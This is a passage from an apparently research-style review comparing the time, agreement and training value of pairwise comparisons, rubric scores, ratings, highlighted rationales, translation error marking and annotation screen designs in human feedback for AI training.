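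Some results from the study support the first objection. Yang and colleagues had eight AI models judge the same work, and all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing than by applying the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 89.0% with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics, which is worse than guessing. If people failed with the rubrics only because scoring is hard for them, the models should have done better. Still, 67 of 84 sampled rubric criteria matched at least one of the six qualities, usually completeness.

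On the second objection, the researchers also generated outputs that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Comparison had a similar advantage on these outputs, but only AI models judged them.

Rubrics can make scores more consistent between graders. Nagl cites a German mock law exam, marked out of 18, in which the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one.

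JudgmentBench shows that comparisons were quicker than these rubrics and better at recovering this particular order. The lawyers never gave a single overall score, so the paper doesn't show that comparing is quicker than giving one.

### Comparisons against simple scores

The clearest result in favour of comparison comes from web search. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six Microsoft employees judged how well web pages answered 51 search queries. Scoring a page on a five-level scale from "Bad" to "Perfect" took a median of 6.33 seconds, while choosing between two pages took 2.87 seconds, and all six employees were quicker at comparing.

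The comparison screen kept the winning page and replaced only the loser, so people usually had just one new page to look at. This explains only some of the time saved. When a comparison included a page the person hadn't seen before, the median time was 3.89 seconds, still well below the time for a score.

People also agreed more when they compared pages than when they scored them. If one person preferred a page, another made the same choice about 76% of the time. When the researchers inferred preferences from each person's scores, agreement was about 66%. However, they broke ties between equal scores at random. If people would have agreed on more than about 80% of the tied pairs, the scores would have shown higher agreement than the comparisons.

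Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, also found an advantage for comparison, but it depends on what counts as one judgment. They asked people how human-like an animated figure's gestures looked and analysed answers from 100 participants. Comparing two clips took 25 seconds on average, while rating two clips took 31 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds per score. People could also play both clips at once when comparing but not when rating.

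The averaged comparisons were more reliable than the ratings, with coefficients of 0.77 and 0.62 respectively, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Most participants (56%) said they preferred comparison, but that majority was too small to rule out an even split.

Rating one clip was quicker than comparing two in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Twenty people trained simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip by judging one- or two-second video clips. They spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute (about 4.3 seconds each) and 8.7 comparisons a minute (about 6.9 seconds each).

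Raters had 30 minutes with either method, so this study can show what their time produced, which Metz and colleagues' simulations could not. On the running and swimming tasks, robots trained with ratings did at least as well as those trained with comparisons. With only seven participants per task, a small difference could easily be due to chance. In answer to questions much like those of the NASA-TLX, participants also said comparisons were more mentally demanding and more discouraging. This contradicts the common claim that comparing is always easier.

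Comparing image captions took almost as long as rating them in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Eight people judged how well captions described pictures, answering ten questions in each format. On average, they took 10.16 seconds to rate a caption from 1 to 5, 9.45 seconds to compare two captioned pictures, and 9.52 seconds to compare two captions for the same picture.

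One person accounts for most of this gap, which the researchers treat as evidence that comparison is quicker. Without the slowest participant, the averages are 9.0 seconds for ratings and 8.9 and 9.1 seconds for the two kinds of comparison.

Agreement was 95% for comparisons of different pictures and 90% for comparisons of captions for the same picture, versus 85% when the researchers converted ratings into comparisons. But the converted ratings weren't of the same pairs, so the direct comparisons may have been easier. In the comparisons of different pictures, the two items were an average of 2.57 points apart on the five-point scale.

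The paintings study avoided this problem because the same experts judged the same paintings both ways. Ratings took about 7 hours in total and comparisons took 108, mostly because each expert rated 50 paintings but compared 612 pairs. That averages about 34 seconds per painting and 42 seconds per pair, with each painting or pair requiring five verdicts on aspects such as composition and brush technique.

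In return, the comparisons were more consistent. All five experts in a group agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared them directly, and on 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues inferred the preferences from ratings. Comparisons also had a higher success rate than ratings (92% against 86%) at separating paintings that the experts had jointly classed as high, medium or low in quality. The experts always did the ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they started comparing. This may have made the comparisons quicker and more consistent.

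### Why the times differ

The answer depends largely on how complicated the scoring task is. The lawyers had to work through as many as 26 criteria for a rubric score but needed only one overall impression for a comparison. The people training robots only had to call a clip good or bad, so comparing could hardly simplify the decision, and it meant watching a second clip.

The effort a comparison takes also depends on how much new material it shows. In the search study, a comparison usually showed one new page. In JudgmentBench, three outputs made three pairs, so the lawyer had already seen both outputs by the last pair. Comparing two unfamiliar captioned pictures requires twice as much looking and reading as rating one.

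The caption study shows how extra reading can cancel out the time saved by an easier decision. Suppose it took four seconds to take in one picture and its caption. A rating would then leave 6.2 of its 10.16 seconds for deciding, while a comparison would leave only 1.5 of its 9.45 seconds. Deciding would be four times as quick, but the total time would hardly change. Minni and colleagues explain their small difference this way. They also cite a study of judgments about art, where deciding presumably takes longer than looking. In that study, a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. The experts judging Chinese paintings didn't show the same saving, but they gave five verdicts on each screen.

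The same reasoning suggests that comparing long answers saves time only if people don't read both in full. If reading an answer takes five minutes and deciding on a score takes one, a rating takes six minutes, while a careful comparison of two new answers takes at least ten.

Comparing two clips takes longer when they look similar. The running robot produced many clips that looked almost alike, and for these a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Across all the robots, a comparison took about 60% longer.

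People also judge similar pairs less reliably. Under Thurstone's formula, people pick the better answer 76% of the time when the averages are one standard deviation apart, but only 57% of the time when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. In the caption study, agreement was lower for captions of the same picture, which were only 1.16 points apart on average. Close pairs are common in RLHF because the two answers often come from the same AI responding to the same request. Choosing pairs that are easy to tell apart would save time and raise agreement, but a reward model might then learn little about small differences.

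### The cost of a ranking

The total time matters more than the time per judgment. Scoring n outputs takes n judgments and ranks the outputs, except for ties. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments.

For two outputs, that is one comparison or two scores. Comparison is cheaper in all these studies, even the one with robots, where a comparison took 6.9 seconds and two ratings took 8.6. But the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of scores. At the median times in JudgmentBench, the totals are:

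| Outputs | Scores | Time to score | Comparisons | Time to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9.5 min | 1 | 1.9 min |
| 3 | 3 | 14.2 min | 3 | 5.8 min |
| 5 | 5 | 23.7 min | 10 | 19.2 min |
| 6 | 6 | 28.4 min | 15 | 28.8 min |
| 10 | 10 | 47.3 min | 45 | 86.4 min |
| 30 | 30 | 2.4 hours | 435 | 13.9 hours |

Comparing every pair of outputs takes longer than scoring each one when there are six or more. JudgmentBench used three outputs per task, the only set size at which the two methods require the same number of judgments.

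If scoring one answer takes s seconds and comparing two takes c seconds, comparing every pair of n answers takes longer than scoring each answer once when n exceeds 1 + 2s/c.

| Study | Items | One score | One comparison | Comparing every pair costs more from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Legal work | 4.73 min | 1.92 min | 6 items |
| Carterette and colleagues | Web pages | 6.33 s | 2.87 s | 6 items |
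| Minni and colleagues | Captioned pictures | 10.16 s | 9.45 s | 4 items |
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings | about 34 s | about 42 s | 3 items |
| Wolfert and Kucherenko | Gesture clips | 15.5 s | 25 s | 3 items |
| White and colleagues | Robot clips | 4.3 s | 6.9 s | 3 items |

The times for legal work and web pages are medians and the others are averages, so the turning points are approximate. JudgmentBench's medians also understate the total hours. Its lawyers spent 242 hours on 3,013 timed judgments, an average of 4.8 minutes each across both methods, which is higher than the median for either one. If a few very slow judgments affected one method more than the other, the true turning point could be above or below six.

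The higher agreement from comparisons can make up for some of the extra time they take, but not always. In the paintings study, the ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. For ratings, the correlation with the full group's ranking was 0.791 for one expert and 0.910 for three. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours on average, while three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total. Using three experts to rate instead of one to compare would therefore have produced a more stable ranking in about a fifth of the time. The correlations for the two methods are measured against different rankings, since each uses the group's ranking by the same method, but the difference in hours is large.

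### Comparing only some of the pairs

Raters don't have to compare every pair, because a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. This held more than 99% of the time in the search study, and no expert in the paintings study broke the pattern in more than 4.5% of cases. A sorting procedure can therefore skip many comparisons. The number it needs for n items grows roughly as n × log₂(n), which is about 59 for 15 items, compared with 105 possible pairs.

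Carterette and colleagues reduced the number further by letting people mark a page as "Bad", which counted as a loss to every other page and removed it from later comparisons. Together, sorting and the "Bad" button would reduce the comparisons needed for 15 pages from 105 to about 40. At the study's median times, all 105 comparisons would take 301 seconds and 40 would take 115. Scoring the 15 pages would take slightly less time, 95 seconds, even though each comparison was more than twice as quick as scoring a page.

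Sorting is also risky when individual comparisons are unreliable. In JudgmentBench, the lawyers produced a good ranking when about 17 of them judged each pair of levels, but a single lawyer's choice was wrong a third of the time. If a sorting procedure accepts a wrong choice and never checks it, an output can end up far from its proper place.

A safer option is to collect a random or carefully spread selection of pairs and fit a statistical model, such as Bradley-Terry, to all the judgments. If an output loses one comparison by mistake, its other comparisons can then offset the error. Zhao and colleagues chose 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each group of 50 paintings. To check whether that was enough, they had an AI model judge every pair and then ranked the paintings using about half of its judgments. This ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all the pairs, and the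 correlation had levelled off well before the halfway point. Human judgments may be noisier than the model's, so people might need to judge more pairs to reach the same correlation.

The lawyers could make about two and a half comparisons in the time it takes to give one rubric score. Scoring 30 outputs would take 142 minutes, enough time for 74 of the 435 possible comparisons, with each output appearing in about five. Comparison is the better use of the lawyers' time if those five comparisons place an output more accurately than one rubric score does. JudgmentBench's results suggest that five comparisons would be more accurate for outputs whose quality differs as clearly as its three levels did, provided that length is an acceptable guide to quality.

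Another way to save time is to show more than two items at once. Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions*, wanted to rank 180 Swedish expressions, in three sets of 60, by how hard they are for learners to understand. Each screen showed four expressions and asked for the easiest and the hardest. Those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. It takes 326 screens to cover all 1,770 pairs in a set. The researchers expected 84 screens to take between 30 and 45 minutes, so all 326 would take roughly two to three hours. To match that, someone comparing one pair at a time would have to spend only four to six seconds on each.

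The study also shows that comparing expressions can require less expertise than labelling them directly. Direct labelling requires knowledge of the official European scale of language levels, so the researchers gave that task to three experts. Anyone with enough Swedish could say which expression looked hardest, and the learners' rankings had correlations of between 0.92 and 0.95 with those of teachers and other professionals. Where comparison lets less specialised people do the work, it may be cheaper even if it takes more hours. In JudgmentBench, the researchers valued the time of lawyers at partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of other lawyers at $125. This eightfold ratio is much larger than the ratio between the two methods' times.

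### Training a reward model

A reward model can learn from pairs scattered across thousands of different requests, with no output appearing more than once or twice, so it doesn't need a complete ranking of its training data. Minni and colleagues trained one model on 12,485 caption ratings and another on the same number of comparisons. Comparing every pair in that dataset would have taken about 78 million judgments. The rank correlation between the models' scores and people's average ratings was 0.887 for the model trained on ratings and 0.880 for the one trained on comparisons.

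At the speeds in the caption study, collecting one set of 12,485 labels would take about 33 hours as comparisons and 35 as ratings, and the two methods worked about equally well for this task. But the researchers derived the comparisons from ratings averaged over several people, which makes them more accurate than one person's quick choice. Comparisons collected directly from people might have produced a weaker model, and so might using only one person's rating for each item.

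A developer can't learn from comparisons alone whether an output is good enough to use, because the better of two answers may still be bad. Adding a few scores can provide this information. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to convert their comparisons into scores from 1 to 5, and the results differed by an average of 0.28 points. When they anchored the scale to three to six paintings per group whose ratings the experts agreed on, the difference fell to 0.16. Finding those paintings required the full set of ratings, but the ratings took only 7 of the study's 115 hours.

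## What do marked passages and written critiques cost compared with a simple choice?

Asking raters to show what is wrong with an output can increase the time needed for a simple choice by less than a tenth, or triple it. The increase depends mostly on how much of the fault-finding they would have done anyway and how many faults they have to record.

### The case for cheap reasons

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the tenant and picks the one with the 30-day deadline. If the rater chose it because of the deadline, they have already found the fault in the other answer, and highlighting "60 days" takes a few more seconds. But a rater who picked an answer for its tidy layout would still have to look for a fault to highlight.

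In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) argued for asking annotators to mark the evidence for their labels. They had people label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight phrases, called rationales, that justified the label. They expected the highlighting to take little extra effort because labelling a review already requires reading it and finding some evidence.

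To test this, they timed two paid students and two of the paper's authors on 150 reviews. Each person labelled 50 reviews, highlighted phrases in another 50 that came with the right label, and did both for the last 50. The times below are per kilobyte of text, or roughly 170 words.

| Person | Label only | Label and highlights | Increase | Highlights per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15 s | 24 s | 58% | 5.0 |
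| Student 2 | 7 s | 30 s | 351% | 10.1 |
| Author 1 | 9 s | 17 s | 92% | 6.5 |
| Author 2 | 25 s | 61 s | 139% | 11.4 |

The argument was partly right. Doing both jobs at once took between 4% and 38% less time than doing them separately, so people saved some reading. But highlighting still increased the time by at least half, and the increase was largest for the two people who highlighted the most. Student 2 labelled reviews at about 25 words a second, which is skimming. Highlighting made this student slow down and read, so much of the 351% is probably time spent reading the review properly.

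With the largest training set, the highlights raised the classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. To use them, Zaidan and colleagues deleted each highlighted phrase in turn and trained the classifier to be less sure of the label without it.

Giving reasons added much less time in a study of web search. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), paid crowdworkers to judge whether a web page was relevant to a search query. Some also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their judgment. Among workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, a judgment took 29 seconds on average with an excerpt and 27 without. These averages leave out beginners and anyone who found the excerpts tedious and quit early.

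Requiring an excerpt also made the workers' judgments more accurate, even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that inventing a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly. If so, asking raters for a reason is useful partly because they have to look for one.

### Marking passages in chatbot answers

The most direct evidence on RLHF comes from CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. They had GPT-4.1 write difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question twice.

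In a pilot, three raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked and wrote a short reason for each. The researchers sorted these reasons into a checklist, with 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy". Four new raters then worked through pairs of answers in three steps:

1. They highlighted passages in both answers that they liked or disliked.
2. They ticked the reasons for each highlight and could add a comment.
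3. They chose the better answer and briefly explained why.

The raters marked 277 answers. On average, they disliked 4.7 passages in an answer and liked 0.5, and ticked 3.8 reasons for each. The passages were about 80 words long, so a highlight often covered a whole paragraph.

The Llama model then used the marks and reasons to rewrite each answer, revising one disliked passage at a time from start to finish. An answer with five disliked passages therefore produced six versions, counting the original. Each pair of neighbouring versions became a comparison for training, with the later version treated as the better one. The 277 answers yielded 1,303 comparisons. Earlier work by Zeqiu Wu and others in 2023 had instead used fine-grained feedback to reward separate parts of an answer.

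The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 36 seconds (9%) longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. CH-Wang and colleagues say the difference was small because even a plain choice required raters to read a demanding question and two long answers. They also cite Zaidan and colleagues as finding little additional burden, but three of the four people in that study took roughly twice as long and the fourth took four and a half times as long.

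The 36 seconds is surprisingly short. A pair of answers received about ten highlights, which leaves three and a half seconds to select each passage and tick nearly four boxes. People in the film review study took 10 to 20 seconds per highlight, including reading. Perhaps marking replaced some of the time raters would otherwise have spent weighing the answers. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers collected the times for plain choices, so differences in the raters or the questions could also have narrowed the gap.

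The figure is also a poor guide to how long written critiques take, because the raters mostly ticked boxes. Typing a 15-word reason at 40 words a minute takes about 22 seconds. Ten such reasons would add nearly four minutes to each pair, more than half the time a plain choice takes.

### What the marks were worth

CH-Wang and colleagues trained the Llama model on different versions of this feedback. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to 40 new questions. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so that a model with a lead of d points should win with probability

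P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Training data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Finished rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Each original answer against its first edit | 1525 |
| Each original answer against its finished rewrite | 1612 |
| Step-by-step edits, cut to 277 comparisons | 1620 |
| Step-by-step edits, all 1,303 comparisons | 1634 |

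The model trained on all the step-by-step edits scored 169 points higher than the one trained on plain choices, which corresponds to a 73% win rate. Because there were so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%.

A footnote in the paper describes the benefit as a rise from 1612 to 1634 points for 9% more of the raters' time. But the model that scored 1612 learned from finished rewrites, which also required the marked passages, so the extra 9% corresponds to the rise from 1465 to 1634.

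Even that comparison doesn't isolate the value of the marks. The researchers first trained the other models to imitate the finished rewrites, but not the model trained on plain choices. Imitation alone didn't raise the score, but it may have helped the later training. More importantly, the study has no model trained on rewrites made without human marks. The Llama model might have improved its answers by criticising them itself, in which case the raters' 36 seconds would explain less of the improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues list this as an experiment they haven't run, and they don't know whether their method would improve larger models.

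They also calculate that their procedure is more than nine times as fast per comparison, because one pair of answers produces about ten comparisons. This is a poor measure because most of the step-by-step comparisons added very little. When they cut those comparisons from 1,303 to 277, the score fell by only 14 points.

The raters agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 on 100 items that all of them judged, but they hardly agreed on which exact passages to mark. The researchers point out that raters didn't have to mark every fault, so a rater who left a passage unmarked might still have agreed with another rater's criticism of it. That seems reasonable, but it also means that one rater's marks are only a sample of an answer's faults.

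### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have much more experience with marking errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators highlight every error in a translation, classify it (as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake, for example) and label it major or minor. A formula then turns the errors into a score.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with two alternatives. In one, translators marked errors in two translations side by side. In the other, they only chose which of the same two translations was better, with options for "much better" and "about the same". The passages were news translated from Chinese into English and from English into German, and averaged 32 and 72 English words respectively. The same three translators judged each translation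 in all three ways.

| Measure | Marking one | Marking two side by side | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per translation (marking one = 100) | 100 | about 120 | about 40 |
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | |
| Shared errors marked alike, English to German | 45% | 79% | |

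The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Marking errors in two translations side by side took about three times as long as choosing between them. An earlier version of the paper estimated that simple choices would cut costs by only a third compared with marking errors in one translation, but Song and colleagues replaced that estimate with the analysis of times in the published version.

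The extra time spent on marking did little to help identify the better translation system. Plain choices and side-by-side marking favoured the same system in nine of ten pairs, and in the tenth the difference wasn't statistically significant for plain choices. But plain choices produced more ties, so they may miss small differences.

When translators saw one translation at a time, they often marked an error in one and missed the same error, or labelled it differently, in the other. Showing them both translations side by side made this much less common. Inconsistent marking can skew a comparison. If two answers both tell the tenant to wait 60 days and a rater marks the mistake in only one, the other looks better than it is.

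Some of that improvement may have come from practice. The translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024. Their consistency also rose for translations that never appeared on the same screen, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the translators' standards, but another year of experience could have had the same effect.

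Side-by-side marking also changed which errors the translators recorded. In the Chinese texts, total marks fell by about a quarter, while major accuracy errors rose by 43%, from 2,120 to 3,027. The translators had reclassified some of these from other categories. But when the researchers checked 50 passages from one system, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked before.

### Does showing more translations save time?

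In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for time. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations, with one to four translations on a screen. They labelled each error only as major or minor, then gave each translation a score.

| Translations on screen | Time per passage | Errors marked | Time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
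| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 40.5 s |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 42.2 s |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 35.3 s |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 38.2 s |

Showing three translations together cut the time by 31%. The researchers attribute this partly to translators not having to reread the source text for each translation. But the translators also marked fewer errors. With two translations on screen, the time fell by 29% and the number of marked errors by about 32%, so each marked error took slightly longer than before. With three, the time per marked error fell by only 13%.

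The translators may have marked fewer errors because they overlooked some, or because comparing translations helped them dismiss trivial ones. Their scores suggest that the quality of their work didn't suffer. Two translators' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 17 points out of 100 when three translations were on screen, and by 20 points when only one was.

### How many faults do the marks capture?

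Raters may notice a fault without marking it. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) tested this by replacing part of a translation with random words, turning "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Raters highlighted errors, labeled their severity and scored each translation. They marked the random words only 56% of the time, but 86% of the damaged translations scored lower than the originals. So in many cases raters apparently noticed that something was wrong and lowered the score without marking the fault.

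Another group, who also had to classify each error, marked the nonsense 76% of the time. They had experience with MQM, which may explain their higher catch rate. Classifying errors took longer, a median of 38 seconds per paragraph compared with 29. When the same people repeated the work two months later, only 29% of their marks overlapped.

A training method that treats unmarked text as sound would teach a model that many faults are acceptable. CH-Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they rewrite only passages that someone disliked.

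Raters who take more time find more errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) compared three groups marking errors in English texts translated into Russian.

| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors marked |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators for a 2024 translation conference | 34 s | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2 min 28 s | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6 min 19 s | 4.66 |

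The second group found about 2.7 more errors than the first in just under two more minutes, or 42 seconds for each additional error. The translators found 1.3 more than the second group in almost four more minutes, or nearly three minutes for each additional error. People seem to find the easy errors first and then take longer and longer to find the rest.

These figures are only a rough guide. The groups had different training, and the translators also had to classify each error, rate its severity from 1 to 5 and give two overall scores. Popov and colleagues cite earlier publications for the 34 seconds, so that figure may not describe the same work as the 0.65 errors. Still, the extra hours made a practical difference. The conference annotators' scores left seven of the eight translation sources, one of them human, statistically indistinguishable, while the professional translators' scores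 separated the eight into seven groups.

### When reasons are expensive

If marking passages adds 9% to the time a simple choice takes, raters could make 109 simple choices in the time they take to mark 100 pairs, so the marks only have to be more useful than nine extra choices. If marking triples the time, the marks have to be more useful than 200 extra choices.

| Study | What raters add | Extra time |
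|---|---|---|
| McDonnell and colleagues | A pasted excerpt from a web page | 7% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Highlights and ticked reasons in two long answers | 9% |
| Zaidan and colleagues | Highlights in a film review | 58% to 351% |
| Song and colleagues | Every error in two translations, classified | about 200% |

Giving reasons adds proportionally more time when texts are short, because the two tasks share little reading. In *ER-Test* (2022), crowdworkers labelled excerpts from film reviews, typically a single sentence long, as positive or negative. A label took 141 seconds on average, and a label with highlights took 263, or 87% longer. Adding highlights to an excerpt that already had a label took 110 seconds, so doing the two tasks separately would have taken 251 seconds, slightly less than doing them together. These times are long for a single sentence, so they probably include reading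 the instructions or waiting.

The researchers then estimated that 48 hours of work would produce either 1,229 labels or 657 labels with highlights. They added each set to the same 1,000 labelled examples and trained a model on each combination. On a separate set of film reviews, accuracy was 89.7% with the 1,229 labels and 89.8% with the 657 labels with highlights. In this case, the highlights were about as useful as the additional labels that raters could have produced in the same time.

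Marking also takes longer when raters have to find all the evidence because, like the lawyers working through a rubric, they can't stop once they have made up their minds. People in the film review study, who were told not to go out of their way to mark everything, took roughly one to three and a half minutes per review. For *ERASER* (2019), two people marked all the evidence in film reviews and took five minutes per review on average. Medical professionals took 31 minutes per medical document. Crowdworkers took 21 minutes to mark the evidence in each text of 800 to 1,500 words and punctuation marks. The researchers had set the payment at $1.50 per text and hadn't expected the task to take so long, so the workers earned only about $4.30 an hour.

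Critiques of computer code and mathematical proofs are likely to take a long time for another reason, which is that the faults can be hard to find. None of these studies timed such critiques, but the Russian translations suggest what to expect. A rater might need an hour to discover that a proof fails at its fortieth line and only a minute to write down why. Asking for a reason adds little time if the rater has already found the gap. But a rater who just picks the more convincing of two proofs may take five minutes, and asking that person for a valid reason could add most of an hour.

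In such cases, raters spend the extra time checking the work, which they could skip when making a simple choice. Better highlighting tools would save little of that time, but help with finding the fault, such as an AI that suggests possible bugs, could save much more. CH-Wang and colleagues also doubt that highlights suit code at all. A missing check, for example, has no passage to mark.

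## How much do screen layout and instructions change effort and error?

Changing the screen can change how much effort raters spend and how many errors they make, even when they make the same kind of judgment. In experiments so far, new layouts have raised accuracy by a few percentage points and cut task time by up to 40%. The largest drop in errors came from new instructions on an unchanged screen. Most of these experiments had fewer than 20 participants, so their results are rough.

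### New screens for comparing

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested a new screen on six trained annotators at Google. The annotators had spent at least six months using the old screen to pick the best of five summaries of an article. The new screen had more readable text, and clicking a word highlighted it everywhere it appeared in the article and the summaries, which was meant to make checking quicker.

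Judgments took longer on the new screen, and the annotators agreed less. Their average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, although it recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items as they got used to the tool. The layout may not be the cause, because the researchers also changed the task. On the new screen, annotators ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked, which is harder than picking one.

The annotators also hardly used the highlighter. They highlighted 1,836 words over about 1,500 judgments, and one of them never highlighted anything. Yet all six said the feature was useful. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel they have to praise a new tool to keep their jobs, which is a good reason to check opinions about a screen against logs of its use.

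*DxHF* (2025) reports a larger experiment that kept the task the same. In it, 160 crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, five times on a standard screen and five times on a new one. The new screen used an AI model to split each answer into short claims, faded the less relevant ones, and drew lines between claims on the same topic. In the tenant's case, it would show "the limit is 30 days" opposite "the limit is 60 days".

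Workers using the new screen matched the dataset's original label 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% on the standard one, but took 18 seconds longer per comparison on average. Some said the new screen made comparing quicker, while others found the extra information distracting, especially for simple questions.

This improvement seems worth the 18 seconds. A developer could get similar accuracy from the standard screen by having three people judge each pair and taking the majority, which would be right 67% of the time if their mistakes were independent. But the two extra judgments would add at least 20 seconds per pair, and probably much more, since the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 10 seconds on a response.

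Getting several preferences from one verdict can also save time. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a screen that arranges clips of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar clips close together. The user selects two groups of clips and says which is better. If one group has five clips and the other has three, the software turns the verdict into five preferences, each between a clip from one group and one from the other.

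Ten people who work with reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes working with groups on this screen and 21 minutes comparing ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs.

The increase overstates the benefit because one judgment comparing two groups counts as several preferences. In simulations, groups chosen by the software trained worse robots than pairs did when both methods supplied the same number of preferences. Groups picked by a simulated user did slightly better than pairs, but the difference could be due to chance. The robots trained by the ten experts scored 61% higher on average with the new screen, but that difference isn't statistically significant either.

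With the new screen, the time per preference fell by almost half. The experts rated the screen as more efficient but harder to use, and the one who trained the best robot with it called the ordinary pairs "less cognitively demanding".

### Telling raters what to look at

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) reduced the effort of comparing by adding a one-sentence explanation. Twelve people compared movements of a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and a person. In half the conditions, a message before the comparisons named the goal for which the software's estimate was uncertain, such as the distance to the laptop.

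The explanations lowered NASA-TLX workload (p = 0.002) and helped the software learn the intended goals better. Merker and colleagues also tested a better way of choosing which movements to show. It improved learning too, but had no measurable effect on workload (p = 0.985).

Directing attention also has a disadvantage, because someone who looks only at the distance to the laptop gives no information about how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In some simulations, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then shrank. One participant said they preferred to balance the goals themselves.

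When participants ranked all four conditions, they didn't significantly prefer the explained versions (p = 0.231). Nor did the explanations make them feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113).

With twelve people, these results can't show that explanations made no difference. For the question about expression, the published test statistic is F = 2.96. The average difference, measured in standard deviations of the differences between people, is

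√(2.96 / 12) ≈ 0.50

and the margin of error for twelve people is

2.20 / √12 ≈ 0.64

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 1.13, so explanations might have made expression slightly harder or much easier. The estimated difference in workload was almost zero, but the true difference could still be as large as 0.6 standard deviations in either direction.

A study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, but it would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. With 160 people, as in *DxHF*, a study would have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference of only 0.22 standard deviations. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large measured effect reaches significance. The explanations probably did reduce workload, but perhaps by less than the study measured.

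### Less time without less effort

Raters can work faster without reporting a lower workload. Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, had 18 people label short texts, such as restaurant reviews, together with AI-written variations on them. One version of the screen showed the words that differed from the original in black and the rest in grey. Participants finished a batch of variations significantly faster with this version, but NASA-TLX workload scores and ease-of-use ratings did not differ significantly.

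One explanation is the fixed length of the sessions. Participants worked for 25 minutes with each version and labelled an average of 84.6 texts with the highlighting and 69.7 without it. If people work steadily throughout either session, the two may feel equally demanding even though each label takes less effort with highlighting. A sample of 18 could also easily miss a moderate difference in workload.

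In *AIANO* (2026), fifteen people did an annotation task with a new tool and with Label Studio, a widely used one. The median time was 10 minutes with Label Studio and 6 with the new tool, and the NASA-TLX workload scores were 34.17 and 22.5. Here people had a task to finish, so a quicker tool also meant less work. But the new tool included AI assistance, so the improvement can't all be attributed to layout.

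| Study | People | Change | Time | Felt effort | Accuracy or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gooding and colleagues | 6 | Highlighter, and ranking instead of one choice | Longer | | Agreement fell |
| *DxHF* | 160 | Answers split into linked claims | 18 s longer | Mixed comments | Accuracy rose 4.7 points |
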